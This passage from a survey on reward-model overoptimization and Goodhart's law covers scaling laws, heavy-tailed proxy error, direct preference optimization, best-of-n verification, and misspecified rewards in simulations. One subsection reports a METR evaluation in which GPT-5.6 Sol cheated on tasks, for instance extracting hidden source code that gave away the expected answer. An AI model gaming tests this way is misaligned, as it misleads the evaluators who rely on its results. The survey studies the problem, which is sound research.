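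The advice is also less exact than it looks, because the ceiling may be well above what a policy can reach. To prove that a policy can get close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses and compare every pair. This uses about M comparisons and ranks all of those responses, but there are far fewer than 2M of them. The achievable gain is then about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when K is large enough. They say the two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other, which holds in the limit of large M. With the 300,000 comparisons and p = 1% of the table, the formula gives 2.0σ, compared with a ceiling of 4.2σ. The useful KL budget could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 8.7 nats, or about 20 to 16,000 samples.

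Noisy labels don't change the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also consider annotators who sometimes prefer the worse response, and who make more mistakes when the two rewards are close. Their construction ranks each response by its share of wins, and for a fixed level of noise, the resulting loss of reward shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

### Testing the law with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 as the gold model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from conversations on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, then ran best-of-n with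 up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

If data are the limiting factor, this peak should grow in proportion to √log M. The table shows the share of variation in peak scores (R²) that each of four formulas explained for the 0.6B proxy under best-of-n. Every formula had a free intercept and slope.

| Formula | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
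|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

√log M explained 97–99% of the variation for all three proxy sizes with exact labels, and about 95–96% with noisy labels, in which a third of the preferences differed from the exact ones. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty. They did not train any policy by reinforcement learning.

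The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M plotted against log M deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart. The difference in fit was not statistically significant for the 0.6B proxy, but it significantly favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

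Two features of the experiment limit how strongly the fit supports the theory. Every increase in M also added prompts, so the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. More seriously, all the test responses were new. In the theory, a policy can gain nothing from responses missing from the comparisons, but a reward model is meant to judge new responses by their resemblance to old ones. The theory applies to the experiment only if a "response" represents a kind of answer that recurs across prompts, and p represents how well preferences carry over. Aouad and colleagues call the connection an analogy.

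They also checked the gold scores for four test prompts and found that none had an exactly normal distribution. All four were skewed towards low scores.

### Why a ceiling does not predict a downturn

Aouad and colleagues plot gold scores against n for four dataset sizes, but they fit their law only to the peaks. They do not state how far the gold score falls after its peak, or whether it only flattens. Their largest n corresponds to 8.0 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues observed a downturn in best-of-n runs that reached 10 nats. The experiment is therefore evidence about how high the true reward can climb, but it does not explain the fall.

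The theory doesn't explain the downturn either. When the ceiling levels off, true reward could level off below it or collapse. The proxy in the proof can't produce a downturn. It scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so under any policy that uses the same comparisons, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward and the expected gap is zero. True reward also can't fall as K grows, because a larger budget still permits every policy that a smaller one allowed.

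True reward can fall only if the proxy scores some responses higher than the data justify. For example, the proxy might be the share of comparisons that a response has won, with exact labels. A response that has beaten 95 of 100 random opponents probably has a reward about 1.6σ above the mean. A response that has won its only comparison averages only 0.56σ above the mean, yet its share of wins is higher, at 100%. If responses with so few comparisons are rare, a small search will usually miss them and choose a response with a long record. A wide search will find one, and the true reward will drop towards 0.56σ while the proxy score reaches its maximum.

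Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make the condition for a downturn exact for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the responses at rank u in the proxy's ordering, on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier to derive the KL distance of best-of-n. The expected true reward is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Raising n shifts the weight towards u = 1, so V can start to fall only if Q does, meaning that responses near the very top of the proxy's ranking are worse than those a little lower.

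The formula also explains why small tests can miss the problem. If the defect affects only the top 0.1% of responses, best-of-10 picks one of them about 1% of the time, while best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

Whether Q turns down depends on how the proxy's errors relate to true quality. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can push the true reward below that of random selection if they vary most for bad responses. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from bad responses. In one simulation, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, true reward fell by 1.94 between its peak and n = 512. A proxy could fail in this way and still rank 83% of pairs correctly.

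A lighter-tailed error can make the goal fall faster as optimization increases, the opposite of what one would expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* analyses such a case, where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal.

### Heavy-tailed error and small KL distances

The square-root ceiling requires light tails, because without them a small KL distance doesn't guarantee a small change in the average proxy reward. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Log-normal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential ones are not. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small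 KL distance from it.

Suppose that the probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Under the starting policy, a score above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. Now let a new policy produce such scores once in every thousand responses and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score rises by about 15, since scores above 10,000 average 15,000 under this distribution. The KL distance is close to

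0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02 nats.

A policy can also gain about 15 at an even smaller KL distance, 0.0003 nats, by scoring above 1 million once in 100,000 responses. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a KL distance of at least 112 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL distance is small. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies close to the starting policy have an enormous proxy reward but almost the same true reward as the starting policy. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The result requires no assumption about how error and true reward are related.

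If error and true reward are instead independent and both light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty has the same effect as raising a selection threshold, and true reward grows without limit if it is unbounded.

A proof that such policies exist doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both the proxy reward and the KL distance grow, and true reward might improve too. They worry more about training that holds KL at a fixed target. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. With heavy-tailed error, more extreme exploits raise the proxy reward while adding little KL. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy can raise it further by giving up some ordinary quality to make room for still more extreme exploits. Kwa and colleagues expect true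 reward to end up near its starting level, but their argument is a toy model, not a proof. Bounding the proxy reward would prevent the catastrophe, although it can distort goals that are themselves heavy-tailed, such as the profits of a trading system.

### Error tails in actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the researchers consider responses from a language model the more relevant test.

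Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best one they found in 1% of its answers would be about 13 nats from the starting policy, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting good ordinary responses would raise the average reward far more at the same distance. They could not search every sequence, so there may be an exploit they missed.

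Given these light tails, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the 2022 downturn in true reward probably came from error that depended on true quality, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Measurements in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) support dependence as an explanation. The paper compares six recent reward models' scores for correct and incorrect answers, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

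This pattern can cause a downturn even if both sets of scores are normal. The largest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. At small n, the higher mean μ_c gives correct answers the advantage. At large n, the larger standard deviation σ_w of incorrect answers matters more, and the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ).

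If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, n* is about 260. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. So a modest difference in variance can determine whether a downturn appears within any practical budget. Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossover, not the exact point where accuracy peaks.

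Reward models that fail in this range may be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers a program can check, for a total of 65 model-task pairs. The answers in the top eighth of proxy scores were worse than average in only six pairs, all of which involved writing code. One model reached its best accuracy at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy even when choosing between just two answers. One of these was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

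A light-tailed score distribution therefore offers little protection. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting n would help, the spread of the highest scores predicted it no better than guessing. The average true quality of the top-scoring answers predicted it very well, and so did ordinary ranking accuracy. But checking quality requires labelled answers, unlike measuring the spread of scores.

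Papers also use "heavy tail" in different senses, which can confuse the comparison. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the proxy scores is for each prompt, and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. The scores in that paper have a fixed maximum, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to it. A proxy can have this kind of tail without the rare, enormous errors that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

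The low failure rate that Gui and colleagues found applies only to small searches. They used 32 responses per prompt, so a defect in the top 1% of scores would affect just over a quarter of their best-of-32 selections. With 1,000 responses per prompt, it would affect practically all selections.

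## Win rates and correct answers as the true score

A gold reward model is itself a learned score, so it may share errors with the proxies it checks. In other language-model studies, the true score is how often a judge prefers the model's response or how often the model's answer is correct. For the proxy, some of these studies use the policy itself as the reward model, and others use a *verifier*, a model or set of tests that checks whether an answer is right.

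### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives train a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They start from the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Any policy therefore has an *implicit reward*, and we can fit the policy to comparisons as if it were a reward model. For each pair, let the margin m be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Training lowers a loss that depends only on m.

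Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared three methods with different losses.

| Method | Loss | Loss as the margin grows beyond 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | Keeps falling slowly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Stays at zero |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each method and size, they made one pass through the data with each of seven values of λ, which led to different KL distances. At the end of the pass and at four earlier points, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summaries of 256 new posts with summaries written by people.

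With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Models with weak penalties reached their best win rate after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL distance kept growing. Since no model saw a comparison twice, repeated data can't explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma model and a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

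IPO overoptimized least, and its largest model showed little or no downturn. SLiC performed much like DPO, although its loss gives no incentive to push the margin beyond 1. Removing that incentive therefore does not seem to be enough to prevent overoptimization. IPO's loss, by contrast, penalizes larger margins.

Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL distance as a smaller one. Here the 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest model was the most robust. The two findings are compatible because in direct preference training a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found larger reward models to be more robust.

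### How well the old formula fits

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which resembles the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The lower error is therefore evidence for using d instead of KL distance, but not for the logarithm.

Better data might distinguish the two curves. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences in shape are hard to detect.

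Although the experiment locates a turning point, it also can't measure the gap or show how it grows. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the average implicit reward of a policy's own responses is λ times its KL distance. At a given λ, the proxy return is therefore just a rescaling of the KL distance on the horizontal axis. There is also no natural way to convert it into a win rate for comparison.

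### What a GPT-4 win rate can stand for

The agreement rates in *AlpacaFarm* suggest that an LLM judge is a reasonable substitute for an average annotator in predicting which of two texts people would prefer. In the *AlpacaFarm* experiment where the downturn disappeared, GPT-4 was both labeller and judge. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 only as the judge and still found a downturn, so a GPT-4 judge can detect one.

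However, a win rate is a poor substitute for average quality because it measures how often summaries win, not by how much. Suppose that training makes 90 out of 100 summaries slightly better than the summaries they are compared with and the other 10 useless. The win rate is 90%, but average quality may have fallen. The win rate also depends on the opponent, so a score against one set of human summaries is a poor guide to the score against another.

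An LLM judge can share biases with the people whose labels trained the policy. Rafailov and colleagues randomized the order of the two summaries to offset a known bias toward one position. Length is harder to correct for because people's comparisons can favour longer answers, and DPO amplifies that preference.

They retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. The corrected model still overoptimized, perhaps even more than before, though its trade-off between KL distance and win rate changed. Length alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall in win rate. In a separate analysis, length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for small models and for small KL budgets, whereas win rates fell at large KL distances.

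In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts and LLM judges looked for errors in mathematical solutions that had passed an automatic verifier. The LLM judges underestimated how many of the solutions were wrong, so a judge that is adequate for comparing summaries may not be adequate for checking proofs.

### Why no reward model does not mean no proxy

Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between a policy's win rate and how often its implicit reward ranked comparisons correctly. This is partly because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined.

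A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain one comparison that favours A over B and one that favours B over A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does the same. Probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% for A, B and C meet this condition, and so do 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss can therefore be at its lowest for a policy that almost always gives C, even though no comparison includes C.

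Rafailov and colleagues then trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree of choices. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data. This toy example shows that the problem can arise, but not how much of the fall in win rates it explains.

Later work has changed the penalty to make such shifts more expensive. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, discuss χPO, a preference-training method that adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence,

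½ Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )².

The χ² penalty grows with the square of the probability ratio, while KL grows with its logarithm. Raising one response from a probability of one in a million to 1% adds about 0.08 nats of KL, but about 50 units of χ² divergence. The χ² penalty strongly discourages a policy from shifting probability to responses that were originally extremely rare. It also has a better worst-case guarantee, which a KL penalty can fail to match at any strength. Huang and colleagues later used the same penalty when choosing among sampled answers.

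### Ranking many attempts at a problem

When problems have a known answer, researchers can measure the true score directly and use the number of samples n as the measure of optimization pressure. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a year before the gold-model experiments. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions reached the correct final answer. On test problems, the system returned the sampled solution with the highest verifier score.

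With the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The smaller system's accuracy rose as the number of solutions sampled per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. By the best-of-n formula, 400 samples correspond to a KL divergence of at most 5.0 nats. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores very highly.

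Their experiments with voting support this explanation. They chose the final answer by a vote among several high-scoring solutions instead of returning the top one. Counting the top three to five votes worked best with 100 solutions, and counting about 30 worked best with 3,200. After a wide search, the single highest score was less reliable than agreement among the solutions just below it.

Even a correct final answer is an imperfect true score. Some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. These count as correct both in the verifier's training data and on the test, so the measured gap doesn't include these errors.

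Whether accuracy falls depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues sampled 20,000 answers per problem and simulated best-of-8,192 with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini, with their reported margins of error.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
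| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | +3.3 ± 4.0 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +7.6 ± 6.1 | +15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +25.4 ± 6.1 | +41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +16.2 ± 6.4 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |

Only the smallest reward model left accuracy below its starting level, and the loss was clearly larger than the margin of error only on GSM8K. A positive entry shows that heavy search with an imperfect scorer can leave a large net gain. It doesn't rule out overoptimization, since accuracy may have been higher at a smaller n.

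The selection rule based on the χ² penalty turned the loss on GSM8K with the smallest reward model into a gain of 0.9 ± 0.9. The rule made little difference where best-of-n already worked well. Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

### A bound on the error from ranking

Huang and colleagues also derive how much damage best-of-n can do. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the starting policy. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as before, because each of the n draws has only its original chance of producing that answer. The mean squared error on selected answers is therefore at most nε², and the average size of the error is at most

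√n · ε.

With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.05 for one sample and 0.5 for 100. At 400 samples it reaches 1, the full width of the scale, so a small average error no longer guarantees anything.

More samples also make a good answer more likely to be available. Huang and colleagues balance the two effects and find that the best n grows roughly as 1/ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and holding the starting policy fixed. Halving the reward model's typical error would then justify only about 1.6 times as many samples. They prove that the error does grow with √n on some problems, up to logarithmic factors, but this is a worst case, and most entries in the table are far better.

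Accuracy can also fall from the start. Yano and colleagues consider the case where incorrect answers score higher on average than correct ones. If the scores of incorrect answers also vary more, accuracy falls steadily as n grows. If the scores of correct answers vary more, accuracy falls at first but recovers at large n, when the best correct answers outscore the best incorrect ones. A developer who stopped increasing n at the first decline would miss this recovery.

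### Accepting the first answer that passes

The curve is different when a verifier only accepts or rejects answers. A program that passes its unit tests cannot score any higher, so the system can return it and stop. Once every problem has an accepted answer, more samples change nothing. The danger is a *false positive*, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 13% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 25% of wrong ones. Each attempt then yields an accepted correct answer with probability 0.13 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.87 × 0.25 = 0.2175. Of the accepted answers, 0.13/0.3475, or about 37%, are correct. This share is the same whether the first accepted answer comes on attempt 1 or attempt 1,000. More attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted answer towards 100%, but the chance of ending up with a correct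 one cannot exceed about 37%.

In general, if the solve rate is p, the verifier accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the limit is

pt / ( pt + (1 − p)f ).

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also concludes, in a more general setting, that drawing more samples removes the sampling error but not the verifier's error.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, extend the calculation to a mixture of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, they use a solve rate of 87% on the easy 58% of tasks and 13% on the rest. The false-positive rate is still 25%. The table shows the results of sampling until an answer passes, up to n attempts. Its last column subtracts one point for every wrong answer returned.

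| Maximum attempts | Tasks with a passing answer | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 88.3% | 67.2% | 21.1% | 46.1 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 69.8% | 25.3% | 44.5 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 43.4 |
| No limit | 100% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 43.2 |

If passing the tests is the proxy and correctness is the true score, the gap between them grows from 11 to 28 percentage points as attempts increase, but accuracy never falls. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, the true score peaks at two attempts. It then falls because later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, since the easy ones have already passed, and on hard tasks wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. If a wrong answer subtracts more than about five times what a correct one adds, the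 best number of attempts is zero.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. They generated 200 programs per task, then ran those that passed HumanEval's original tests on a much larger set of hidden tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. They don't estimate how much harm a wrong program actually does, which would vary between a classroom exercise and security software.

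Weaker models also produced more false positives. In the worked example, any model that solves more than 71.6% of tasks on its first attempt beats unlimited sampling from the weaker one. For this reason, several of the weaker models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Using the original tests as both the verifier and the benchmark would have hidden the gap. Much of the gap came from tasks with especially poor tests, so better tests could raise the limit considerably.

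*Mining or Synthesis?* shows why passing answers are less trustworthy when few samples pass. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and one answer in ten passes, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in fifty passes, about half are wrong. Human checks of mathematical solutions confirmed that false positives were more common on problems that needed more samples. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proves that when a system ranks all the samples and then decides whether to accept the winner, its chance of accepting a bad answer on hard prompts can grow with the number of samples.

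Running the verifier several times on each answer doesn't help if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that a majority vote can even lower the limit if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, a wrong answer that passes a single check 70% of the time wins a majority of three independent checks 78% of the time.

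### One measurement with cheating

An evaluation of an OpenAI model shows how much the definition of success can matter. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, and discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

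METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and discarding attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. Even the lowest depends on how well METR detected cheating, because undetected cases would still count as successes.

Counting every solution that passes the tests (the proxy) gives a time horizon more than 20 times as long as counting only legitimate solutions (the goal). METR did not vary the optimization pressure, so this comparison gives only one point on the curve. METR also notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

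## Misspecified rewards in simulated environments

In the language-model experiments, the true score comes from a model, a person or a set of tests, any of which can be wrong. In a simulated environment, researchers can define one reward function as the true goal and another as the proxy, then calculate or simulate both returns for any policy, so a fall in true return can't be the result of scoring errors by a judge.

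### Random rewards in small environments

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in thousands of small environments of four kinds to estimate how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers true return.

| Environment | What the agent does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Moves around a grid or waits, until it reaches one of two end cells | 2×2 to 14×14 cells |
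| Cliff | Crosses a grid to a goal, with a 50% risk of slipping on moves beside a cliff | 2×2 to 9×9 cells |
| Random | Takes actions whose effects follow randomly drawn probabilities | 2 to 512 states |
| Tree | Picks a branch at each step; half the leaves end the run and half lead back to the root | 2 to 9 levels |

For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of their values to zero. One of the two, R₀, was the true reward. The proxies were ten blends of R₀ with the other function, R₁:

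Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t between 0 and 1.

A larger t gives a worse proxy.

They measured optimization pressure by how little randomness remained in the policy, rather than by KL distance. In one version, the policy maximized the proxy return plus α times its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A large α gives a nearly random policy, and an α near zero gives the best policy for the proxy. They defined the pressure as e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1, and tested 27 levels between 0.01 and 0.99. A second version, which made actions with a higher expected proxy return exponentially more likely, gave similar results.

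Returns were rescaled so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The damage was measured as the drop in true return, which is the highest true return at any optimization pressure minus the true return at full pressure. The drop was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

The 19.3% share counts every drop, however small, and small drops were far more common than large ones. It also depends on how the team sampled rewards. Designers don't choose proxies by blending random numbers, so the share is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

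The team also varied one property at a time in random environments. The further the proxy was from the true reward, the larger the drop and the earlier the turning point. Even for quite distant proxies, the fitted average drop was only about 0.03. Drops also grew slightly with the discount factor, and therefore with the effective horizon. The number of states had no detectable effect. The correlation for the number of actions was only −0.06, though Karwowski and colleagues call the effect surprisingly significant.

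### Why the true return turns at a boundary

Their explanation begins with how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The return is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions. If we treat the visit frequencies η(s, a) as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each reward function has an uphill direction that is the same everywhere. The possible points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides whose corners are policies that never randomize. The angle between two rewards is the angle between their uphill directions within this shape. If this angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

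Suppose a delivery van comes to amber lights and turn-offs to a bypass equally often, and its choices don't affect which it comes to next. Let x be the share of amber lights at which it drives on, and y the share of turn-offs it takes. Each policy is then a point (x, y) in the unit square. The proxy is average speed, which gives x + 2y. The true return is 2y − x, because driving on at amber is dangerous.

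*Steepest ascent* moves a policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From the centre of the square, y rises twice as fast as x until the path reaches the top edge, which it then follows to the corner.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Top edge | 0.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Before true return starts to fall, the benefit of taking the bypass outweighs the harm from driving through amber lights. At the highest optimization pressure, the van already takes every bypass, so it can raise the proxy return only by driving through more amber lights.

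The angles determine whether such a turn lowers the true return. The proxy points 27° from the perpendicular to the top edge, and the true reward points 53° from the proxy. If the true reward were within 27° of the proxy, the true return could not fall along that edge.

In a larger environment, the path meets many boundaries. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. Later segments therefore point further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true return more likely as optimization continues. They expect ordinary training methods to follow a similar path.

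The true return falls because the improvements that helped both returns have run out. The proxy overrates each amber light by the same amount throughout, so this mechanism requires neither noise nor unfamiliar inputs, the two causes Gao and colleagues proposed for language models.

### An early-stopping rule and its cost

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose that the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy, and that the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ away from the step. If that sum exceeds 90°, some possible true reward would fall. Since the proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, the rule is to stop before the first step for which

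proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the proxy's steepest possible gain per unit of distance. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.) For the van, the gain is 2.24 per unit before the turn and 1 after it. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 1.79, so the rule stops the van at the top edge, where its true return is highest.

The rule guarantees that the return has not fallen along the path for any true reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance never increases, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case return of any point on the path.

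However, the rule also stops when continuing would help. Suppose the van is an ambulance whose true return is 2.2x + 0.4y. This reward also lies 53° from the proxy, so the rule again stops at the top edge, with a true return of 2.05. Continuing to the corner would have raised the true return to 2.6.

In the experiments, the rule eliminated every drop but often lost a lot of true return. The table shows the loss for the entropy version of training. "Path" is a gridworld whose rewards favour one randomly drawn route.

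| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Gridworld | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

For cases where full optimization caused a drop, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the loss from early stopping to the size of the drop. The fit implies that stopping early is better on average only when the drop exceeds about 0.21 of the range between the worst and best policies. Most drops were much smaller. The stopping rule therefore suits situations where any decline is unacceptable, but is a poor way to maximize average return.

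A developer would also have to estimate θ. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training stops sooner than necessary. Estimating visit frequencies also takes a lot of computation in large environments.

### Plausible proxies and larger networks

Random rewards show how a drop in true return can arise, but not whether a sensible designer's proxy would cause one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxies of the kind a designer might choose. They then trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

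| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True return as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Fell abruptly |
| COVID policy | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
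| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Fell abruptly |
| Atari game Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Atari game Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No fall |
| Blood glucose control | Measures health risk instead of cost | Fell without an abrupt change |

In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp. For example, if 20 highway cars travel at 18 metres per second while one car merges at 15, the average speed is 17.9. If that car stops on the ramp instead and the others speed up to 20, the average rises to 19.0, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

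In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward also included the political cost of restrictions imposed before the public could see a reason for them.

The glucose result depends on whose goal is treated as the true one. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed a patient who wants the lowest expected cost. At their prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, but the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive. For a patient who cared only about health, it would have been an improvement.

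They also varied three other kinds of pressure, each in a single environment:

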